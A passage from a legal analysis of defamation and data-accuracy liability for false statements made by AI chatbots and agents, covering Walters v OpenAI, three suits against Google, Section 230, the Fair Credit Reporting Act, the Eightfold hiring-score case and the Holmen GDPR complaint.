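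Caterer A would have more evidence to draw on. Asking the user which firm they meant eliminated mix-ups in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's tests. If caterer A could show that rival operators use such a check, industry practice would count against an operator that does not. But caterer A would still have to pay an expert to testify about that practice, which could easily cost more than the profit on a lunch for sixty.

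In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) also thinks ordinary defamation law can deal with language models. He thinks a developer should be liable if a defective design caused the statement, or if the developer kept publishing it after learning of the error, even though no human wrote the words. He cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone company faced libel liability because its directory printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear".

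The warnings helped OpenAI on this ground too. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the court counted them as part of reasonable care, alongside the work to reduce errors. But a warning is a poor substitute for checking, because it does not make an answer more accurate and protects the described party only if the user acts on it.

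### Actual malice and damages

The court also treated Walters as a public figure, at least on gun rights, because he had joined that debate voluntarily and had a large radio audience. He objected that nobody had been debating embezzlement at SAF until ChatGPT invented it, and that a defendant cannot make a claimant a public figure by creating the controversy. The objection has some force, but the court defined the controversy more broadly. Walters therefore needed clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

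Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the statement before Riehl read it. He argued that OpenAI's warnings proved the company knew it was spreading falsehoods, and quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". The court saw the warnings as a sign of care. It was right to reject the malice argument, because a company can know that some answers are false without knowing that a particular answer is probably false.

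A notice can supply that knowledge. Musser and colleagues describe an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been convicted of bribery. OpenAI filtered out the claim. They argue that a court should have found actual malice if OpenAI had ignored a credible notice when it was able to block the statement. Volokh took a similar view in Reason (2025), discussing a complaint that Google kept publishing false statements after its executives and lawyers knew about them. Walters had not notified OpenAI of the false statement before he sued. Caterer A is a private business, so it would probably need to prove only negligence to recover an actual loss, but a notice would strengthen that claim too.

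Walters's claim for damages was weaker still, because he testified that he had suffered no harm and was not seeking compensation. American law sometimes presumes harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but the court held that his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia law requires the claimant to ask for a correction or retraction first and he had not done so. Walters said asking would have been pointless, since the conversation was over and Riehl already knew the truth. Goldman thinks Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted he had suffered no harm. Caterer A did lose a booking, so this part of the ruling would not defeat its claim if it could prove that the user went elsewhere because of the false statement.

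### Users who cannot check, and agents that do not wait

*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, July 2026) still gave the trial court's judgment as the outcome of the case. A trial court's order does not bind other courts, so its influence depends on how they read it. The law firm Benesch reads it broadly, as a ruling that OpenAI's warnings refuted any claim that its chatbot was stating facts. Goldman points out that if warnings are enough, lawsuits of this kind are over, because every company can display one. The Munich judges rejected this defence, but Google has relied on it in the American case *Keene*.

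A narrower reading fits the order better, because the judge asked about a reader in Riehl's position. Unlike Riehl, the caterer's customer has no inspection record to compare with the agent's summary and no friend to call about it. The customer also hired a rival because of the summary, which is good evidence that they believed it.

Citations make it even harder to argue that no one would take the text as fact. Riehl's version of ChatGPT could not search the web and told him so. An agent that reports a closure and links to an inspectorate's website gives the user a reason to believe it. The operator could reply that the link also lets the user check the claim, and this is a fair point if the linked page is easy to read and plainly names a different firm. The warning also becomes less effective as products improve. Musser and colleagues quote OpenAI's acknowledgement that made-up statements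 can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models.

A user who passes on a false accusation may also be liable. Fuller warns in *Defamation by AI* (2026) that claims against people who repeat made-up statements could multiply even if AI companies keep winning. Riehl avoided this risk because he checked the accusation against Walters and did not publish it.

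The ruling offers little guidance when an agent rejects caterer A and books a rival before anyone reads its reasons. With no reader, a warning cannot help, and there may be no publication and so no defamation claim. If the user reads the explanation the next day, publication has occurred, but caterer A has already lost the booking. Caterer A could argue that telling the agent counts as telling the user, since the agent can already make contracts in the user's name. No court in these cases has had to decide that. Unless courts accept the argument, an operator would face less defamation risk from an agent that silently acts on a false belief than from one that first shows it to the user.

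## Three American suits against Google: warnings ignored and customers lost

The plaintiffs in three American suits against Google have a stronger factual case than Mark Walters had against OpenAI. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, lists customers who left after searching for it on Google. James Keene, an author, and Robby Starbuck, a political activist, say Google kept publishing false accusations after they complained. No court has decided whether Google is liable in any of the three suits, so the plaintiffs' accounts remain allegations.

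### Wolf River Electric's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024, its staff found an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices, such as pressuring homeowners and hiding fees. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River, according to the company's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint.

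The overview linked to four pages. Two of them, an April 2022 announcement by the attorney general and a news report, covered a lawsuit against ten other parties and did not mention Wolf River. The other two were a newspaper article about hidden fees in solar sales and a customer's review. Wolf River says neither of these reported a lawsuit against it.

As in Munich, Google's autocomplete led people towards the accusation by suggesting "lawsuit" after Wolf River's name. The details in the overviews varied with the search. One dated the lawsuit to 2022, while another dated it to March 2024 and described Wolf River as a lender, although it makes no loans. Some overviews advised readers to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River says that several customers did. A Reddit user repeated the accusation as fact, and an AI agent researching the company later could mistake that post for independent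 confirmation.

All the customers Wolf River Electric lists left between 3 and 11 March 2025. One ended a $39,680 contract and mentioned the lawsuits that came up when he "Googled" the company. Another turned down a $26,400 proposal. A third cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had explained that the statements were false. A non-profit organisation withdrew from solar and lighting projects worth about $174,000, citing several lawsuits involving the attorney general's office. Together, these deals were worth about $390,000.

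The company claims far more than that. In a letter sent to Google with the complaint, its lawyers put the loss for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. In June 2025 they raised their estimate of the damages to between $110 million and $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes both estimates from a court order.

The listed contracts come to less than 2% of the $24.7 million, and all of them fell through in 2025, so Wolf River needs evidence about 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancellations late that year, and that former customers blamed what they had found through Google. Testimony from those customers could show why they left. For sales that never began, Wolf River would have to rely on a general fall in business,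 as the boiler-maker did in *Ratcliffe v Evans*, and separate the overview's effect from everything else that affected demand for solar panels that year.

A contract's price also overstates the loss, because a company that doesn't install a $150,000 system doesn't pay for the panels and labour. Google can also look for other reasons customers left. Wolf River denies that the newspaper article and the reviews reported a lawsuit, but it doesn't deny that they mentioned the company, so some customers may have left because of genuine criticism. One worried customer sent a sales representative a screenshot of the overview, which is useful evidence because it proves what that customer had read.

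Wolf River knows about these losses only because the customers had already signed contracts or were talking to its sales staff, so they gave a reason when they left. It has no record of people who read the overview and never called. Caterer A would have no record of any of its losses, because an agent that rules out a firm at the start never contacts it.

### What a private company has to prove

The Volokh Conspiracy considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. A private claimant generally has to prove only negligence. The US Supreme Court has justified this lower standard by reasoning that public figures, unlike private claimants, have usually chosen to enter public debate and can answer a false statement through the media.

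A private claimant who proves negligence can get compensation for proven harm. But if the statement concerns a matter of public interest, the claimant must prove actual malice to get punitive damages or damages that the court presumes without evidence of harm. The attorney general's consumer fraud lawsuit is probably such a matter. Wolf River demanded presumed damages in its letter as well as compensation for its financial loss. If it can prove only negligence, it may have to base its claim for damages on the lost contracts alone.

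Minnesota law may also reduce the plaintiff's advantage. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), the state's supreme court required companies suing the media to prove actual malice when the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest in the area. Google could invoke that rule only by presenting itself as part of the media, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that it only passes on what others have written.

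The case has made little progress on these questions because the parties spent months disputing which court should hear it. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025. Large companies often prefer federal courts, partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases. A defendant from another state can make this move if more than $75,000 is at stake, but only within 30 days of when it could tell that the case qualifies. On 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google had missed this deadline because it could tell from the $24.7 million letter in March, and he sent the case back to the Minnesota court. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that four of Wolf River's officers, whom some overviews named, have joined the suit.

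報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of AI defamation disputes, found that the state court had not ruled on the substance of the case by 15 November 2026. None of the five disputes it examined had produced an award of damages. One involved the Australian mayor who threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. He gave up mainly because of the cost, and a small caterer would face the same obstacle.

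### Keene: an apology, and the same claim a year later

James Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* tells his story. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, citing Wikipedia, stated that he was serving life without parole, and later that he had murdered three women. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. In the series, Keene befriends a suspected serial killer in prison, so the AI may have confused the two men.

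Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) gives Keene's account of what followed. He complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and after 27 June 2025. He says Google apologised privately and explained that its AI had made an unknown error. On 15 June 2026, an overview again stated that he was serving life without parole, and this time named a town in North Carolina.

Keene sued in Illinois, and the case is now in the federal court for the state's northern district. Google asked Judge Thomas Durkin to dismiss it, arguing that overviews are a starting point for research and that a notice saying AI "may include mistakes" keeps ordinary users from reading them as fact. Mealey's also reported this argument in *Google* (2026). In September 2026 the judge let part of the case proceed. According to Bot Mutiny, he found that the parties disagreed about whether the notice had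 appeared, which he could not resolve without evidence. He also treated Keene as a public figure for this dispute, so Keene must prove actual malice.

The ruling does not reject Google's defence. Even if evidence shows that every reader saw the notice, the court will still have to decide whether a general warning can stop "is serving a life sentence" from being a statement of fact. Keene acknowledges that the court dismissed one exhibit at Google's request, and he has dropped the related allegations.

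On 14 October, Keene filed an amended complaint with newer statements. One overview from July 2026 called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and one from September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says that he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. His complaints in 2025 concerned the life sentence, so Google could not have learned from them that a claim about guns was false. The overview of June 2026 is much better evidence that Google ignored a warning than the newer statements are, because it repeated the accusation for which, on his account, Google had apologised.

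Google could argue that it fixed the first error and that a later version of its system made the mistake again. That argument would help only if the company had also taken reasonable steps to stop the claim from returning, such as testing new versions against errors already reported. Google had not filed a response to the amended complaint by mid-October.

Keene names people who he says saw the same or similar overviews, which should help him prove publication. On the first page of the complaint he gives a minimum of $2.5 million in damages, but on a later page he asks for "$250.000.000", apparently meaning $250 million. He leaves the amount of any specific financial loss to be determined later.

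### Starbuck: 22 statements after two letters

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker in Tennessee, first sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he had joined the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. That case was settled in August 2025, and under the settlement he advises Meta on political bias and errors in its AI. Two months later he sued Google for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. The court's opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), is the fullest American treatment so far of a company that allegedly knew about its AI's errors.

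In December 2023, Starbuck found that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained publicly on X, tagging Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. That month Google merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini, and Starbuck complained on X again. He wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

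Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI made after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assaults, a shooting and a part in the Capitol riot, as well as claims that he had a criminal record and an ex-wife, who does not exist. He says the AI invented all of this, and often the sources too. Google did not argue in court that any of it was true. In public, the company said his complaints mostly concerned errors by Bard that it had dealt with in 2023, which does not explain the 22 statements from 2025.

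At this stage, Judge Adams had to treat Starbuck's factual allegations as true and ask only whether Starbuck could possibly win. Federal courts, including the one hearing Keene's case, apply a higher standard and require a claim to be plausible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes Delaware's rules as unusually permissive. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion, that an AI's answer can be defamatory, so the judge took no position on whether the claim is legally sound.

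Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received the statements, and that there was no publication if he had typed the questions himself and nobody else saw the answers. He replied that his children and colleagues had seen the statements, and that two people had approached him in 2025 after Google's AI told them about assault allegations or about the riot. The judge accepted this for now, without requiring names. Starbuck's lawyer conceded that the two people would eventually have to be identified and questioned.

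Google also relied on the Walters judgment, but Adams found that it did not fit the case. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, including the warnings that Riehl saw. In Starbuck's case neither side had submitted Google's warnings, and the judge would not guess which users had seen them. Delaware law also differs in that the test is whether a reader would understand a statement as defamatory, not whether the reader believed it. A sceptical user's disbelief would therefore not by itself defeat a claim over an AI's false description of someone, although it would reduce the damages.

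On damages, Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had not described a specific harm to his reputation. Unlike Delaware, Tennessee does not presume harm from certain serious accusations, but it accepts emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck described his fear that somebody who believed the accusations would attack him or his family, and he said that the FBI was investigating death threats against him. The judge held that this was enough under either state's law. Wolf River and caterer A cannot rely on emotional distress because they are companies, so they have to show lost income.

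### The chatbot as a witness against Google

Starbuck alleges that the AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users. He also says it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to harm people whose politics Google's executives dislike.

Google replied that Starbuck had used manipulative prompts to provoke the admission, and that he could not accuse the AI of constantly making things up and then ask the court to believe what it said about the number of users. Adams refused to dismiss either allegation. She thought it possible that the AI keeps track of its users and that it "can review and understand its own programming" (also quoted in Claims Journal, 2026). If the AI was right about the bias, Google had harmed Starbuck on purpose. She called this theory sensational but said the court would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence.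 Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) also singles out the theory as a way to prove actual malice.

The theory is weak evidence. A language model writes its answers from patterns in its training data and from the text in front of it. It has no access to other people's conversations unless the company connects it to those records, and it has no memory of the meetings where executives decided how to build it. Models also easily invent precise figures such as 2,843,917. If a user suggests a conspiracy and keeps asking about it, the model may well produce a confession.

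The allegations matter mainly because they let Starbuck ask Google for its server logs, its internal instructions to the model and its staff's messages about him, any of which would be far better evidence than the AI's own account. But other claimants can copy the method. Anyone with a grievance can get a confession from a chatbot in an afternoon, and if that is enough to get past a motion to dismiss, the company will have to pay for months of legal work before a judge can test it. Starbuck had other support for his claim, so the court did not have to decide whether a confession would be enough by itself.

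### How a notice can turn an error into recklessness

Until someone complains about a false statement, a company can argue that it knew its AI made mistakes but did not know about this one, a defence that worked for OpenAI. A complaint that identifies the statement removes that defence. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, a court could find that an AI company published false statements knowingly or recklessly if someone alerted it that its software regularly made those specific statements about a person or business and it did not take prompt and reasonable steps to stop them.

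A complaint alone does not prove this. Newspapers often receive angry denials of true stories, and a paper that trusts its reporter and sources may reasonably stand by what it printed. An AI operator has no reporter to trust, but it can compare the statement with the pages the AI used. If none of them supports the statement, the operator has no reason left to think it is true, and if the AI keeps repeating it after that, the mistake is no longer innocent.

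The people responsible for the publication must also have acted with actual malice themselves, so a claimant cannot simply add up what different parts of the company knew. Google argued that letters to its lawyers were not evidence of what its engineers knew. Adams doubted that the legal department played no part in policing the AI's statements, since managing such a system is a team effort. Her doubt is justified, because a company could otherwise protect itself by never forwarding complaints to anyone able to act on them.

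The judge said one way Starbuck could prove his case would be to show that his letters identified the statements he is suing over and reached the people who oversee the AI, and that those people could have acted but did not. She did not know what the letters contained, because neither side had submitted them. Their contents could become the main weakness of his case. The letters came before all 22 statements, so they could have warned Google only about accusations the AI had already made. If the AI later invented new ones, Google will say that nobody had warned it about those.

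Repeated complaints partly answer this objection. A company told for almost two years that its AI invents crimes for one man has good reason to doubt the next crime it attributes to him, even if the details are new. Starbuck similarly argues that his complaints about Bard also count as warnings about Gemini. The judge allowed the argument because Google had combined the two systems and they might share a defect, though she left open how strong this evidence is. Google can answer that a different model makes different mistakes, so its engineers' records of what changed between the two will matter.

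Stopping an AI from inventing accusations is also harder than deleting an article. If one sentence is blocked, the AI can still express the same claim in other words or make up another. OpenAI's older model returned an error message when users asked about the Australian mayor. That protects the person completely, but it would also hide true information, and a business would lose customers if an agent could no longer mention it. A more precise remedy is for the operator to require its AI to have a source that names the person or firm before repeating any accusation about them.

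A notice can also help a private business bring a claim for injurious falsehood, which requires more than carelessness. Such a claim becomes realistic if caterer A tells the operator that inspectors closed a different firm, and the agent still tells another user that they closed caterer A. The notice does not help caterer A recover for the booking it has already lost. For that it would have to prove negligence, and Reason suggests that a private claimant could recover proven losses by showing that the company had designed its AI carelessly.

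### Section 230: whose words are they?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields American websites in most cases from liability for what their users post. Courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create, even "in part". A review site is therefore immune from a defamation claim over a customer's review, but not over one that its own staff wrote.

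If Section 230 covered AI Overviews, Google could ignore Keene's and Starbuck's complaints without becoming liable, under the rule in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). In that case, a man repeatedly told AOL that anonymous posts falsely connected him with T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even after he had complained.

The argument for immunity is that an overview only condenses other people's pages, much as a search engine shows extracts from them. *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from the American law firm Katten, cites *Goddard v. Google* (2009) in its discussion of the statute. Google had offered advertisers a tool that suggested keywords, and the court held that this neutral tool did not make Google a co-author of allegedly fraudulent advertisements. Google could likewise describe its AI as a neutral tool that handles every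 subject, including Minnesota solar companies, in the same way.

This argument works only if the information came from somebody else. No other website had published that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, so the law could hold no other author responsible. Wolf River Electric anticipated this defence in its complaint, stating that Google had created the statements, not merely stored them or provided access to them. The Hoover Institution's discussion takes the broader position that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. That seems right when the AI invents a claim, but less certain when it accurately summarises a false page, because the page's author provided the accusation.

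Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, arguing only about publication, actual malice and damages. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Mealey's reports a Section 230 argument in Keene's case, and the federal ruling on Wolf River concerned only the missed deadline. Google may have good tactical reasons not to raise Section 230. The defence is most likely to fail in these cases, because apparently no source contained the statements, and a defeat would make it harder to use in a case about a faithful summary.

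Many descriptions by AI agents fall between an invention and a faithful summary. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Suppose a local newspaper correctly reports that inspectors closed caterer A for one afternoon because of a burst pipe, and the agent shortens this to "inspectors closed caterer A". Every word of the shorter sentence came from the newspaper, but the agent removed the details that made the report harmless. On that court's reasoning, the operator would have contributed what misled the user, and Section 230 should not protect it.

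## Credit reports and hiring scores: older duties to describe people and companies accurately

Wolf River Electric, Keene and Starbuck had to find the false statements themselves, because nobody had a duty to show them what Google's AI had written about them. Credit bureaus work under stricter rules. Like an AI agent, a credit bureau collects information about somebody who takes no part in the exchange and gives a summary to a lender, landlord or employer who acts on it. In the United States, people can see what the bureau holds about them and have errors corrected, and an employer must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. European data protection law gives people similar rights. Companies have hardly any of these rights and usually have to sue for defamation, as a builder in Vermont did.

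### A builder wrongly reported as bankrupt

In July 1976, Dun & Bradstreet, an agency that sells credit reports on businesses, wrongly told five subscribers that the contractor Greenmoss Builders had filed for bankruptcy. The report also badly misstated what Greenmoss owned and owed. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985), traced the bankruptcy error to a 17-year-old student whom the agency paid to read bankruptcy filings. The student had attributed to Greenmoss a petition filed by one of its former employees. The agency usually checked such reports with the business concerned, but it did not check this one.

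Greenmoss learned of the report the same day from its bank, which had received it. The agency sent its subscribers a correction about a week later but refused to tell Greenmoss who they were, so Greenmoss could not explain the mistake to them itself. Greenmoss sued for defamation, and a jury awarded it $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages.

The agency argued that Greenmoss could not receive punitive damages without proving actual malice. The Supreme Court let the award stand, five votes to four, because that requirement applies to matters of public interest and the report concerned a private matter. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dun and Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc* reads the decision as denying constitutional protection to companies outside the media, such as credit agencies. The lead opinion is narrower, relying on the report's subject and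 its audience of five subscribers, whose contracts forbade them to pass it on. On this reading, an AI operator's protection can vary from one statement to the next.

Caterer A could benefit from the ruling, since the agent's message reached only one user. If a court also regarded the subject as private, caterer A could claim presumed damages without showing that it lost a particular customer. But the operator could reply that a kitchen's closure for poor hygiene concerns public health, whereas a small builder's bankruptcy matters mainly to its creditors. Caterer A would also need to find out about the statement first. Greenmoss learned of the false report from its bank, but caterer A has no similar source.

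### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

Congress dealt with that problem for individuals in 1970, in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. To explain why, *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026) cites the bill's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, who told the Senate about a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered their drinking, marital quarrels and affairs, and much of the information came from conversations with neighbours. People who lost a job or a loan over such a file could not answer it, because they did not know it existed.

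The Act applies to consumer reporting agencies, which are businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about individuals, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative, to supply reports to others. A consumer report is any communication from such an agency that meets two conditions. It must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and someone must use it, or the agency must expect someone to use it, to decide whether the person qualifies for a job, for personal credit or insurance, or for certain other purposes.

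An employer that wants a report on a job applicant must first say so in a separate document and get the applicant's permission. The agency that prepares the report must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". An agency can comply with this rule and still issue a false report, if its procedures were reasonable. But the duty applies before anybody complains. The Munich court left open whether Google has such a duty for its AI Overviews.

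If the employer intends to reject the applicant because of the report, it must first send the applicant a copy and an explanation of their rights. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the employer must then wait a reasonable time before deciding, and send a second notice if it rejects the applicant. The applicant can also ask the agency for the information in their file and its sources. The agency must investigate anything the applicant disputes, normally within 30 days, and correct any error. For each wilful violation, it owes between $100 and $1,000, even if the applicant cannot prove a loss, and a court can add punitive damages.

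An agency must do more than receive a complaint to satisfy its duty to investigate. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited the late fees and interest back to her. She alleged that three agencies had not reasonably investigated her disputes, and a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss her claim.

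Sending people a copy of the report before rejecting them would do the most to prevent the errors that AI agents make. Suppose a restaurant is about to turn down a cook because a report attributes another man's conviction to him. If the cook sees the report first, he can tell at once that it describes somebody else, even if neither the restaurant nor the agency has noticed. This step delays the decision, which an employer can tolerate more easily than a user who wants lunch for sixty booked this afternoon. The Act also bars most defamation and negligence claims over information disclosed under it, unless the agency acted with malice or intent to injure.

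### TransUnion v. Ramirez: a name on a terrorism list

The best-known case under the Act began with mistaken identity. TransUnion, one of the large American credit bureaus, sold an extra service that warned businesses if a customer's name appeared on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. According to Midpage's *Sergio Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC*, the software compared only names. In February 2011, a car dealer ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez, saw the warning and refused to sell him a car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

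Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file and received two mailings. The first contained his credit report without the warning. The second was a letter naming the people on the list whom he might match, but it omitted the required summary of his rights and clear instructions for disputing the match. A person described by an AI agent could face a similar difficulty, because the agent may give that person a different answer from the one it gave the user.

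Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people who had received such letters between January and July 2011. Hinshaw's *TransUnion Hit with Record $60 Million Dollar Verdict in FCRA Class Action* (2017) reports that the jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit's *Sergio L. Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020) upheld the verdict but cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 per person. The judges found that TransUnion had known its practice was unlawful. Another appeals court had ruled against the company in 2010 over the same kind of warning.

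In 2021, the Supreme Court decided that most of these people could not sue in federal court because they had not shown a concrete harm. The Court compared the false warnings to defamation, which requires that a statement reach a third party. According to *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*, a later order of the trial court, both sides had agreed that TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 people to potential creditors during those seven months, and that the warnings about the other 6,332 stayed in its files. The majority likened these files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

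Four justices dissented. Justice Kagan did not think it speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell these too. More than a fifth of the group had their reports sent out within seven months, which supports her view. But the ruling greatly reduced what TransUnion stood to pay. At the appeals court's rate, the total would have fallen from about $40 million for the whole group to about $9 million for the 1,853. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, reports that the later settlement covered only people whose warning had reached a third party.

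Claimants may be able to avoid the restriction by suing in state court, which can also hear claims under the Act. Littler, an employment law firm, describes a split among California's appeal courts over whether claimants there must show concrete harm.

The ruling matters less for AI agents than for credit bureaus, because an agent usually writes a description at a user's request, so few false descriptions go unread. It is harder to establish who read them. Without TransUnion's records of which reports it had sent, nobody could have separated the 1,853 people whose reports went out from the rest. A person described by an agent needs the operator's logs to show that someone received the description, and no general American law requires the operator to keep them or hand them over before a lawsuit.

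### Eightfold: is an AI's assessment of a person a consumer report?

In January 2026, two job applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a Californian company whose software ranks applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. They want the court to apply the 1970 Act to AI. They allege that the software combines an applicant's résumé with the employer's own data and information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, then predicts the applicant's suitability on a scale from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Employers often look only at the highest-ranked applicants. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software also labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

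Erin Kistler has worked in product and project management for about 19 years. In December 2025 she applied for two senior positions at PayPal and was not invited to an interview. She does not say which statement about her was wrong, and would struggle to, because neither PayPal nor Eightfold showed her any. A defamation claim would fail without such a statement, but under the Act, failing to provide the report is itself a violation, so she does not have to prove that it contains an error.

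The Act also covers evaluations, which defamation law handles badly because it is difficult to prove that "introvert" or a score of 2.5 is false. Even so, a right to dispute such a score may achieve little. If the software recorded the wrong degree or missed two years of work, the applicant can point that out and the company can correct it, but there is no similar way to check a prediction about a job the applicant never got.

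Eightfold denies that the Act applies. It argues that it makes software which employers build into their own hiring systems and use internally, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The case has moved to a federal court in California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) described the case in September. The law firm expects her to consider whether Eightfold is a reporting agency, whether its scores are consumer reports, and whether the Act's exemption for first-hand experience applies. Under that exemption, an employer can describe a former employee's work without becoming a reporting agency.

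Much depends on where the information comes from. Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide. Kistler and Bhaumik quote its marketing and its privacy policy, which mention outside sources and more than a billion profiles. These documents are good evidence that Eightfold gathers outside data, but weaker evidence that it looked up Kistler, because a company can train a model on a billion other people's careers and then give it only an applicant's résumé. In 2024, the federal consumer finance regulator suggested that even collecting data to train a scoring system could make a company a reporting agency, but it withdrew this guidance in 2025. The statute did not change, but the plaintiffs can no longer cite the guidance as the regulator's current view.

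Polenberg (2026), in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, argues that the Act regulates businesses that compile and sell reports, not tools that respond to a prompt, because the developer of such a tool does not choose whom to assess or when. This distinction is weak because credit bureaus respond to requests too. The dealer decided when to check Ramirez, and TransUnion was still responsible for the warning.

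Polenberg is more persuasive when he proposes that courts ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to somebody else, and who controlled how the system worked. If an employer enters its own applicants' résumés into software and sets the criteria, the answer is mostly the employer. If a user gives an AI agent only a name, the answer is the operator, whose system selects the sources, determines which facts belong to that person and writes the description. By Polenberg's test, a general AI agent that researches a job applicant is more like a reporting agency than Eightfold is by its own description of its product.

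Operators have other ways to stay outside the Act. An agent that is free to use may not meet the Act's fee requirement. OpenAI's terms forbid using output about a person for hiring or lending decisions, so the company can say it doesn't expect anyone to use its answers that way. Such a clause may not be enough. Kistler and Bhaumik cite a 2013 warning from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, that makers of background-check apps do not escape it just by saying they are not reporting agencies. The clause would be more convincing if the agent refused to assess job applicants. If the agent compares three named nannies on request, the operator will find it hard to argue that it didn't expect the user to rely on the answer when hiring one.

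The employer's duties depend on the same classification. An employer that looks up an applicant on the web is doing its own research, and the Act does not require it to give the applicant a copy of what it finds. If a court treats an AI agent as a tool for that research, the employer can reject applicants because of the agent's summary without showing it to them.

### Holmen: a European duty to keep personal data accurate

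The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, covers nearly every organisation that processes information about living people, not only reporting agencies. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* explains that Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong for the purpose they use it for. People can also ask what data a company holds about them and demand that it correct errors.

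Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and gone to prison (Smith, 2025, *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*). The story was invented, but it included his real home town and correct details about his family. noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation, helped him complain to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust its model so that it stops producing false ones.

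As far as anyone knows, only Holmen had read the accusation when ChatGPT produced it, so an American court would probably find no publication and no concrete harm. The GDPR's accuracy duty requires neither, because it concerns how the company handles the data, not what a reader does with it. In noyb's view, a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes does not replace accuracy either, although a similar warning helped OpenAI win against Walters.

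There is less evidence in the Holmen case than in the German injunction cases. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* reports that the outlet tried to reproduce the accusation with ChatGPT and four other AI systems and failed. noyb said the accusation could be reconstructed from other accounts but did not share proof. Without the complete conversation, nobody can rule out that Holmen's earlier messages influenced the answer. The accusation would be false either way, but such influence would affect how much OpenAI could reasonably have done to prevent it.

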